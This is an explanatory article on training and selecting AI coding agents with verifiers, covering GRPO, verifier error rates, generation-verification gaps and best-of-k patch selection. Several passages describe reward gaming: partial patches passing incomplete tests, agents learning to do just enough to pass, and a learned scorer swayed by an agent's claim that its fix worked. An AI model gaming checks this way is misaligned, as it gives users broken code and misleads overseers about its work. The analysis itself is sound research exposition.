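# The Verification Bottleneck in Training AI Coding Agents

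## How coding agents are trained on feedback

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to run shell commands, search and edit files, and submit a finished change. Developers train these agents partly by trial and error. The model being trained, called the generator (or policy), tries a programming task many times, and each complete try is called an attempt (or rollout). A verifier, which can be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person, evaluates each result. The reward is a number computed from the verifier's verdict, and a training algorithm tries to raise it by adjusting the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

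### From a bug report to a reward

DeepChem is an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user reported that its datasets gave the wrong size after an edit. The user had built a dataset of ten rows and used the method `set_shard` to replace the contents with a copy one row shorter, but `get_shape` still returned ten. All four arrays (data, labels, weights and identifiers) should have had nine rows. The user guessed that the fix was simple, and the maintainers only had to add one line.

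Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) present this bug in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* as an example of the tasks they use. The agent gets the text of the report and an environment, which is a runnable copy of the project from before the fix. The copy contains neither the maintainers' line nor the test they wrote for it. On each turn the model writes some reasoning and one command, and the environment returns the output. In a sensible attempt, the model might run a short script to reproduce the bug, search for `set_shard`, edit the file, run the script again and submit.

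The training system then runs the maintainers' test on the edited project. The attempt gets a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails, so a nearly correct patch gets the same reward as an empty one. The system makes ten attempts at the same bug, compares their rewards, and adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The DeepChem test removes a row from each of the four arrays but checks the row count of only two, the data and the labels. The task also doesn't require any older tests to keep passing. A patch that fixed only the shapes of the data and label arrays would get the same score of 1 as the maintainers' fix, and so would a patch that fixed all four but broke something elsewhere in the library.

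### Why the check might be the scarce part

The bottleneck claim is that attempts are easy to generate, but learning depends on knowing which of them are good. There is little dispute about the first half. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, one cluster of the company's machines runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once. Alibaba's Qwen Team argues for the second half in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team thinks coding agents have reversed the old intuition in computing that checking a solution is easier than finding one, because a verifier only ever approximates what the user wanted, and users often cannot spell that out until they see a result that gets it wrong.

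Some early numbers fit the bottleneck claim. For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues used a script to collect 64,689 Python tasks from GitHub, each with a human solution. Building working environments and validated tests for 2,438 of them took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. The researchers chose to set up only 11 of the 358 projects, which accounts for part of the drop in tasks. But the same study also has evidence against the claim. The trained agent kept improving as the researchers added successful attempts, and they ran out of budget for sampling long before they ran out of tasks, so at that scale the limit was the number of attempts they could sample. The claim is therefore best read as applying to developers who can already afford to sample heavily.

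### Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code, without feedback on whether the code works.

The simplest way to add a verifier's verdict to training is rejection sampling. Developers run the agent many times, keep the attempts that the verifier accepts, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed, roughly one in eleven. A single pass of fine-tuning on those attempts raised its score to about 20%. Much of that gain probably came from following the tool format more reliably rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. The format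 was the original model's main trouble (it would issue two commands in a turn that allowed one), and the researchers excluded turns with such errors from the fine-tuning.

A model can learn from another model's attempts. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising its score on the same benchmark from 7.0% to 20.6%. *SWE-smith* (2025), which introduced a larger set of training tasks, also relies mainly on fine-tuning a "student" model on successful attempts.

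A model trained with rejection sampling learns nothing from the discarded attempts. Some fine-tuning methods partly address this. *GLM-5* (2026) describes one that keeps the mistaken parts of an attempt in the training text but excludes them from the loss, so that the model learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. Reinforcement learning goes further and pushes the model away from whole attempts that failed.

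The usual version for code is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, introduced the name. Until then, developers commonly trained chat models against a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a function that gives a reward of 10 if the answer is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. The training used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and in following checkable instructions. Adding the reward model's scores to this check made the results worse. The DeepChem reward is the same kind of function, with a test suite in place of an answer key.

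### The group-normalised update

A raw reward of 1 carries little information until one knows how hard the task was. Older methods trained another network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Sample a group of G attempts, score them all, and compute for each one an advantage:

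advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent makes 8 attempts at the DeepChem bug, 2 of them pass, and the verdicts are all correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (This divides by the group size when computing the variance, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Dividing by one less, as some software does, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

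Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the core of the weight update as follows, leaving out the usual safeguards against overly large steps:

change in weights = η × (1/G) × Σ (advantage of attempt i × ∇ log π(attempt i))

Here π(attempt i) is the probability the model assigns to that attempt, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely, and η sets the step size. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

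With pass/fail rewards, the share of attempts that pass fixes everything:

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard task and strongly discourages a lone failure on an easy one. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Golubev and colleagues dropped attempts with zero advantage. For the second stage of training, they also removed tasks that the agent had never solved or had solved more than two-thirds of the time, which left 2,028 of the original 7,249 tasks. The two stages of reinforcement learning, with groups of ten attempts, raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 20% to 39%.

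Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the false starts in an attempt that eventually passed and the sound investigation in one that failed at the last edit. An attempt can run to dozens of commands, so this is an imprecise way to assign credit, and Golubev and colleagues list it among the main unsolved problems of their method.

GRPO with test-based rewards is still in use, for instance in *CodeMidas* (September 2026), a paper on building training tasks from existing code. Developers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The company Cursor doesn't, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that dividing would magnify small differences in reward between equally correct attempts. These differences can arise because Cursor's rewards also cover things like coding style and length. If eight attempts all pass but one loses 0.01 for being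 long-winded, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to fail. *GLM-5* keeps the division for its reasoning training, which uses groups of 32 attempts. Rewards there are strictly pass or fail, so equally correct attempts get the same reward.

### Right and wrong verdicts

All of this arithmetic takes the verdicts as given. A verifier can go wrong in two ways:

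| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solution is right | True positive | False negative |
| Solution is wrong | False positive | True negative |

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. TPR minus FPR, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

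The half-repaired DeepChem patch would be a false positive. False negatives often come from tests that check for a detail missing from the issue, such as the exact name of a new function. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks with signs of this problem because the agent could only have guessed the name. Rad and colleagues expect both errors to be worse in code than in short-answer mathematics, since test suites are incomplete and a programming task has many correct solutions.

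When most attempts fail, a verifier with low error rates can still accept enough wrong solutions to make up a large share of the training data. Suppose 20 of 200 attempts are right, and the verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It accepts 18 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, so a third of the solutions kept by rejection sampling are wrong, even though J is fairly high at 0.85.

The main kinds of verifier tend to fail in different places:

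- Tests run the code and compare its behaviour with what their author expected. They are cheap to run, but cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.
- Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, which leaves open whether the statement proved was the one that mattered.
- Model judges are language models that grade the work, including qualities no test covers, though a model under training can learn to exploit their weaknesses.
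- People come closest to judging what the user wanted, and are far too slow and expensive to review every attempt.

### Training, choosing and scoring

Developers use verifiers for more than training, and Pan and colleagues used them in three ways in one study. First, they used test suites to select the 491 attempts for fine-tuning. Second, they used test results to train another model to estimate how likely an attempt is to be correct. When the agent faced a new issue, it made several attempts and this model chose one to submit, which raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0%. Such a model is useful because a new bug report usually comes without a test for its fix. Third, they used SWE-bench's own tests to measure the scores.

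At run time, a false positive gives one user a bad patch. During training, it changes the model's weights and affects every attempt the model makes afterwards. In a benchmark, it inflates the published score, but a benchmark can also mislead when every verdict is correct. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. A memorised fix does repair the bug, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a bug it had never seen.

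A further risk of using the same kind of check for training and scoring is that an agent can raise its score by learning to do just enough to pass. Golubev and colleagues trained an agent on GitHub issues with pass/fail tests, and its score rose from 11% to 39% on other GitHub issues with pass/fail tests. They kept the two sets of tasks separate, which guards against memorised answers but not against this risk.

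## What the gap between generating and verifying is

Checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box, while filling in a hard one may take an hour. A computer can quickly multiply two large primes, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time. If programs worked the same way, a developer could let a model write code that is only sometimes correct and use quick checks to pick out the correct attempts.

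### Whether checking is easier than finding

Sudoku and factorisation both belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that for some of these problems no method can find solutions quickly. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that this is weak support for the general intuition that verifying is easier than generating, because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check. The post gives the counterexample of writing a program that eventually stops, which is trivial, while deciding whether a given program will stop is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

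Several commenters thought this comparison was unfair, since the writer can choose an easy program while the checker must handle any program. One compared it to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anybody can make a twelve-inch pile, and if someone delivers a pile too close to six inches to judge easily, the checker can ask for a taller one. Another noted that in the theory of NP, "verify" means checking a solution together with a proof. For example, a product of two primes is easy to make and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to recognise on its own, but easy to recognise if its maker also supplies the two primes. Similarly, a checker could require a proof that a program stops, and send back any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow.

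Asking for a taller pile helps less if the person making it is trying to fool the checker. A verifier has to handle any input, and an adversary will look for the ones it gets wrong, including some that don't look borderline. Training can unintentionally create a similar pressure, because it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

The commenters disagreed about how bad this is for software. Some argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place and the defender has to look everywhere. Others replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, and that AI systems could do the searching. That would help only with the flaws they find. One failing input is enough to prove a program wrong, but proving it right by testing requires covering every case.

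A language model may be unable to carry out a check that is easy in theory. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to solve 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and then judge their own grids. Keeping only the grids that Qwen-2 72B approved raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. Filtering the three smaller Qwen-2 models' grids the same way made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that pretraining data includes many worked checks of mathematics but few of Sudoku.

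### What Rice's theorem rules out

The halting problem is one case of Rice's theorem, a much broader result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program does (such as whether it sorts every list correctly) rather than on how its text looks (such as whether it contains a loop). If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

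No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P and write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then sorts its input list by a standard method. The new program sorts correctly if P stops, and never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

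Ordinary programs can still often be checked. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls always stops. A tool can also answer "don't know", or make mistakes only by rejecting good programs. According to the programming newsletter Computer Things, a perfect bug finder is impossible in general, but checks for a specific domain and specific kinds of input can be possible. Those checks take time and effort. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem that covers both discovering true statements about a program and checking statements that someone else supplies. They conclude that discovering the statements is harder than checking them.

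Verifiers also fail for more ordinary reasons. The DeepChem test would pass a partial fix because nobody wrote the two extra lines needed to catch it.

### Whether coding agents have reversed the order

*The Verification Horizon*, published by the Qwen Team in June 2026, also cites Rice's theorem to argue that a perfect verifier is not a realistic target. The team's claim that verification has become harder than generation for coding agents needs a different argument, because the theorem applied just as much when models could barely write code.

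The team bases that claim mainly on the gap between what a verifier measures and what the user wants. It argues that a good verifier must be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to the user's intent, and reliable when a model optimises against it. Unit tests, model judges and human experts each meet only two of these requirements.

Still, the claim of a reversal is ambiguous. If "generating" means producing a complete and plausible patch, it has clearly become easier than establishing that the patch does what the user wanted. But it isn't clearly easier if it means producing a patch that does what the user wanted, because a vague request is a problem for the generator too. The team also doesn't measure the difficulty of generating and verifying on the same tasks. Its experiments support the narrower claim that a verifier good enough for a weaker generator may stop being good enough as the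 generator improves. The reversal is plausible for open-ended work, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the user wants. But in competitive programming, the problem statement defines correct behaviour exactly, and verification can still add a great deal.

### Two quantities with one name

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" for two different quantities. For Song and colleagues, it is the improvement that comes from filtering or reweighting a generator's attempts:

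gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator and g is the verifier. J(f) is the expected utility of f, meaning the average true quality of its attempts, and is unrelated to Youden's J. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each attempt by a weight that depends on the verifier's score. In rejection sampling, the weight is 1 for attempts that score above a threshold and 0 for the rest. On pass/fail tasks, the gap is then the accuracy of the accepted attempts minus the accuracy of all attempts, and a larger gap is better.

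A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good the verifier. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible for that prompt, then averages across prompts. Improving from 99% to 99.5% on a prompt is a gap of 0.005 but a relative gap of 0.5.

They list three conditions for a model to improve by training on its filtered attempts:

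- The attempts must vary in quality. If the model gives the same answer every time, there is nothing to select.
- The verifier must be informative, so that filtering or reweighting raises the average quality.
- The training step must reproduce the improved mixture of attempts with little loss. The gain from training is then at least the gap minus that loss.

The measured gain can also exceed the gap for uninteresting reasons. For example, the model may learn an expected format, as probably happened in Golubev and colleagues' first round of fine-tuning. Song and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the gap itself instead of comparing scores before and after training.

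*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation-verification gap" to mean coverage minus the success rate of the attempt that the verifier selects. This is the share of problems for which a correct attempt exists but the verifier selects a wrong one, so smaller is better. "Selection gap" is a less confusing name for it.

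Suppose the verifier picks one attempt at random from those it accepts. The gain from filtering is then selected accuracy minus average accuracy, and the selection gap is coverage minus selected accuracy. Their sum is coverage minus average accuracy, which depends only on the generator. With a fixed set of attempts, a better verifier therefore raises the gain from filtering and lowers the selection gap by the same amount.

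Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, published figures from which one can calculate both quantities for code. They trained a verifier called Arbiter, which reads a contest problem and a candidate program, runs its own tests, and gives a verdict without seeing the official tests. They then had it choose among 64 programs per problem, written by two older Qwen models for two benchmarks of programming problems. These are the results when Arbiter judged each program once, in percent, with the gaps in percentage points:

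| Generator and benchmark | Average accuracy | Selected accuracy | Coverage | Gain from filtering | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, LiveCodeBench | 74.7 | 87.7 | 92.6 | 13.0 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, OJBench | 28.9 | 43.6 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, OJBench | 37.1 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

With 8 programs per problem, the larger model's gain on OJBench was 12.9 points and its selection gap was 5.6. Both were larger with 64 programs, since more attempts raised coverage faster than Arbiter could make use of it. "The gap grew" could therefore be good or bad news, depending on how a paper defines the gap.

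These gains also don't show that a model checks code better than it writes it, because Arbiter is a newer model than either generator and has special training and tools for running code.

### How much a verdict is worth

For a verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, one can work out the accuracy of the accepted attempts from three numbers: its TPR, its FPR, and p, the share of all attempts that are right. Right attempts that it accepts make up p × TPR of the total, and wrong attempts that it accepts make up (1 − p) × FPR. So:

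accepted accuracy = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

If a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 checks 1,000 attempts at a moderately difficult task, where p is 0.4, it accepts 360 of the 400 correct attempts and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. The share of correct attempts rises from 40% overall to 75% among those accepted. On a hard task, where p is 0.01, the verifier accepts 9 of the 10 correct attempts and 198 of the 990 wrong ones, so the share rises from 1% to about 4%. That is more than a fourfold improvement, but about 96% of the solutions a model would learn from would still be wrong. To reach 75% on the hard task with the same TPR, the verifier would need an FPR of about 0.003.

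Subtracting p from accepted accuracy gives the gain from filtering, which simplifies to:

gain = p × (1 − p) × (TPR − FPR) / share of attempts accepted

The gain is positive only if Youden's J is positive. For a verifier with fixed error rates above zero, the gain shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this quantity verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and tested how well it predicts actual improvement. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers, and let each solver retry until the verifier accepted an answer or the solver reached a limit on tries. The predictions were more accurate with a limit of ten tries than with a limit of three, as expected from a formula that assumes unlimited retries.

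Youden's J determines whether filtering helps at all, but it is a poor guide to what share of the accepted programs will be right. In one of Deng and colleagues' training runs, the verifier accepted 77% of the right programs on hard contest problems, and 78% of those it accepted were right. A third of the programs in that benchmark are right, which implies an FPR of about 11%. In a second run, they added a penalty for accepting wrong programs. The TPR fell to 63% and the FPR to about 7%, so Youden's J dropped from roughly 0.66 to 0.55, yet the share of accepted programs that were right rose to 81%. That share depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, which had gone up. However, the second verifier rejected more right programs, which is a serious drawback on tasks where right programs are rare.

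The worked example is also optimistic because it treats the two rates as fixed. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, though not code. Verifiers recognised fewer right answers on harder problems, so the TPR tended to fall where p was already low. The FPR depended more on which model had written the answer, and verifiers missed more of the errors made by strong generators. So as a model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to catch. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found a related problem with test suites built mainly from model-generated data, which missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones.

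### Measurements on mathematics

Song and colleagues made the first broad set of measurements, using base models from 2024 and earlier, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. For each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, they sampled 128 answers from a model and had it judge each one once. They compared several ways of judging, such as reading the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", or having it write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 10.

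They report that almost none of these methods produced a positive gap in small models, but their detailed results are more mixed. The claim roughly holds for Qwen-1.5 0.5B on GSM8K, whereas Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6 percentage points and Llama-2 7B up to 2.3.

The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least when models wrote out their reasoning before scoring. In the Qwen-1.5 family, it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip at 7 billion. The absolute gap had no such trend, and the relative gap's trend mostly disappeared in the fine-tuned chat models tested. The gap was larger when a stronger verifier was used with the same generator, and smaller when a stronger generator was used with the same verifier.

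Newer reasoning models don't fit the first of these trends. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing by checking their own answers, and gained most when they checked a model from another family. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the model has already gained most of the benefit of checking its own work by the time it finishes an attempt.

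Factual questions, by contrast, leave little to work out. When Song and colleagues used trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point in most cases, even for models that answered 40% correctly. They concluded that a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. But in *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts and found that each could confirm a fact before it could produce it, though more training usually closed the gap. Much of the disagreement may arise because their questions included candidate answers from outside the model, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers.

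### Measurements on code

Deng and colleagues' selection results only partly match Song and colleagues' finding that stronger generators leave a smaller gap. Moving from the 30B to the 235B generator reduced the gain on LiveCodeBench from 16.4 to 13.0 points but raised it on OJBench from 14.7 to 16.2. The formula for the gain may explain the difference, because it contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is largest when half the attempts are right. With the stronger generator, the share of correct attempts moved further above half on LiveCodeBench but rose closer to half on OJBench, which is harder.

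The same study tested how well current models judge code. Its benchmark contains 900 programs, written by five models and five human programmers, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Since only a third of the programs are correct, a verifier that rejected everything would score 67%. On the harder problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 67% and Qwen3.6-35B 65% without running any code, no better than rejecting everything. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82% and the best model 91%, also without running code. Training and tools raised the Qwen model, now called Arbiter, to 84.5%.

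Models also err by being too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often reject code that meets its stated requirements. Even so, their judgments can be good enough for choosing training data. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), fine-tuning on solutions picked by model judges worked about as well as fine-tuning on solutions that passed structured test suites, and better than fine-tuning on solutions selected with minimal checks.

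Deng and colleagues also had the models support each rejection with an input that makes the program fail, which an outside judge could confirm. This is the easy case in the LessWrong argument, because a claim that code is faulty comes with evidence. The test used 1,046 faulty programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests until a user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 found a breaking input for 67% of these programs, and the best model found one for 77%. An acceptance comes with no comparable evidence, since a search for a breaking input can fail either because the program is correct or because the fault is hard to find. All of these programs were written for contest problems that define correctness exactly, so the figures probably overstate how well the same models would judge a patch for a loosely worded bug report.

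## Choosing among many attempts

A model that fixes a certain bug once in ten tries has about a 96% chance of fixing it at least once in thirty. Repeated sampling takes advantage of this in three steps:

1. Run the model k times on the same task, each time from a fresh copy of the project. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Have a verifier check or score every attempt.
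3. Submit an attempt that the verifier accepts, or the one with the highest score.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, which is the score a perfect verifier would reach. Best@k is the share of tasks solved by the attempt an actual verifier picks. The selection gap is the difference between the two.

Running exactly k attempts per task gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. Researchers usually draw a larger number N, count the c right ones, and work out how often a random subset of k would contain at least one of them:

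pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), averaged over tasks

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N, so the fraction is the chance that all k are wrong. With 2 right attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The simpler formula 1 − 0.8³ gives 0.49, which is too low because it allows the same attempt to be drawn twice.

Pass@k also depends on how successes are spread over tasks. If a model solves each task half the time, its pass@10 is 99.9%. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@10 is 50%, the same as its pass@1.

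### Coverage grows faster than selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how many more problems a model could solve with repeated attempts. The researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of GitHub issues that need changes to only one file. One attempt solved 15.9% of the issues and 250 attempts solved 56%. The best single-attempt system then available solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same agent software, for less than a third of the price.

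However, the 56% measures coverage using the benchmark's own tests, so a user with a new bug could not count on the same success rate.

Brown and colleagues tried to select answers to mathematics problems without an answer key. They sampled up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. As the number of answers per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected answers by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

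The gap widens because extra samples mostly add coverage of problems where right answers are rare. A majority vote will almost certainly miss a right answer that turns up 10 times in 10,000. Even a verifier with a low false positive rate accepts mostly wrong answers on such problems, as in the previous section's hard-task example. Picking the answer with the highest reward model score doesn't solve this, because each extra wrong answer is another one the model might score far too high.

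The plateau came from the limits of those selection methods, since the model's attempts included valid solutions that a better verifier could have picked. The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to problems from GSM8K, an easier benchmark, and found that over 90% of it was valid, including on problems that the model rarely solved.

They also give two warnings about software tests:

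- 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues had flaky test suites, which can pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next. In two issues, for example, the fix involves Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's patches didn't impose an order and passed only on lucky runs. Removing the flaky issues left the overall results similar.
- In CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they could check had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Some tests demanded one particular output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out.

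Faults in a test suite matter more when an agent makes many attempts. If the suite accepts 1% of bad patches, and the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 bad patches will pass. Measuring pass@k for large k therefore requires better tests than measuring pass@1.

### The resampling ceiling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked how far a weak model can get by trying again until its program passes. On any one task, the limit is the accepted accuracy from the previous section, the probability that a program is right given that the verifier accepts it. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept something, but they don't change the probability that an accepted program is right. If a strong model's first try is right more often than the weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't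 match it, however many attempts it makes.

They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to check whether accepted programs were correct. For each model they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The weaker a model was on a single try, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger suites. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they accepted a program that also converted decimals to whole numbers.

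This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of the errors made by strong models. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that verifiers accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. A weak model can do worse on the second measure because it writes more wrong programs.

They then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a set number of points, and finding no passing program earned 0. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. More generally, the best limit was often below ten, although with small penalties some models, such as the Code Llama family, did best with many more. These results do not count the computation used for each attempt.

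It may seem odd that later attempts are worse, since each one is a fresh draw. The reason is that easy tasks get an accepted program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks. The researchers illustrate this with a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B. For this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a right program on 87% of attempts, and 42% are hard, with a right program on 13%. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks, those numbers give:

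| Attempt | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42% |
| All later ones | 4.4 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Total | 71.6 | 28.4 | 72% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a right one, the third attempt does more harm than good. If the harm is twice the benefit, the second attempt does, and if it is ten times the benefit, it is better not to use the model at all. When wrong programs carry no penalty, more attempts raise accuracy from 56% to at most 72%. Programs accepted on the first attempt are correct 84% of the time. Accuracy with unlimited attempts is lower because resampling eventually produces an accepted program for every hard task, and most of those programs are wrong.

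The ceiling applies only if the verifier accepts some wrong programs and judges each program separately, so the result doesn't directly cover a selector that compares attempts. The model and the verifier must also stay the same from one attempt to the next, which rules out an agent that reads the test output and revises its work. In the experiments, the tests were also assumed never to reject a correct program. The ceiling doesn't require this assumption, because with unlimited attempts a verifier that rejects some correct programs, but not all, mainly causes delay. For a given false positive rate, though, such a verifier also lowers the ceiling.

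If the verifier improves between rounds, the ceiling rises. On the hard tasks in the example, 37% of accepted programs are correct when the false positive rate is 25%. Halving that rate to 12.5% raises the share to 54%, and halving it again raises it to about 71%. For this to work, the new tests have to catch errors that the old ones missed, and they also have to be run on programs accepted in earlier rounds.

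### How software agents pick a patch

An agent working on a new bug has no ready-made tests for it, so Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained a model to write them. It explores the project, looks at the existing tests, and writes a script of ten new ones meant to reproduce the bug and probe unusual inputs. They trained another model to read a whole attempt and say whether it is correct, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as a score. Pan and colleagues used the same kind of scorer.

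They compared the two methods on 26 attempts per issue from their 32-billion-parameter agent. The agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues with one attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of them. The solve rate levelled off at 43.7% with selection by tests and at 42.8% with selection by the learned scorer.

The tests mostly didn't distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and wrong patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, or crashed even on the correct fix. A few, which the researchers call toxic, passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

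The scorer had a different weakness. Its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the final patch, without the agent's reasoning and commands, even though the patch alone determines whether the bug is fixed. In one wrong attempt that it rated correct, its attention was highest on passages where the agent said its fix worked.

Combining them gave 51.0%. The combined score is

score = number of new tests passed + probability of "yes"

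and it applies only to patches that the scorer ranks near the top and that do best on the project's existing tests. The number of tests passed is a whole number and the probability lies between 0 and 1, so the tests decide first and the scorer breaks ties. Limiting the choice to patches that the scorer likes also reduces the damage from toxic tests. Using only the existing tests together with the scorer gave 47.4%, so the generated tests were worth a further 3.6 points.

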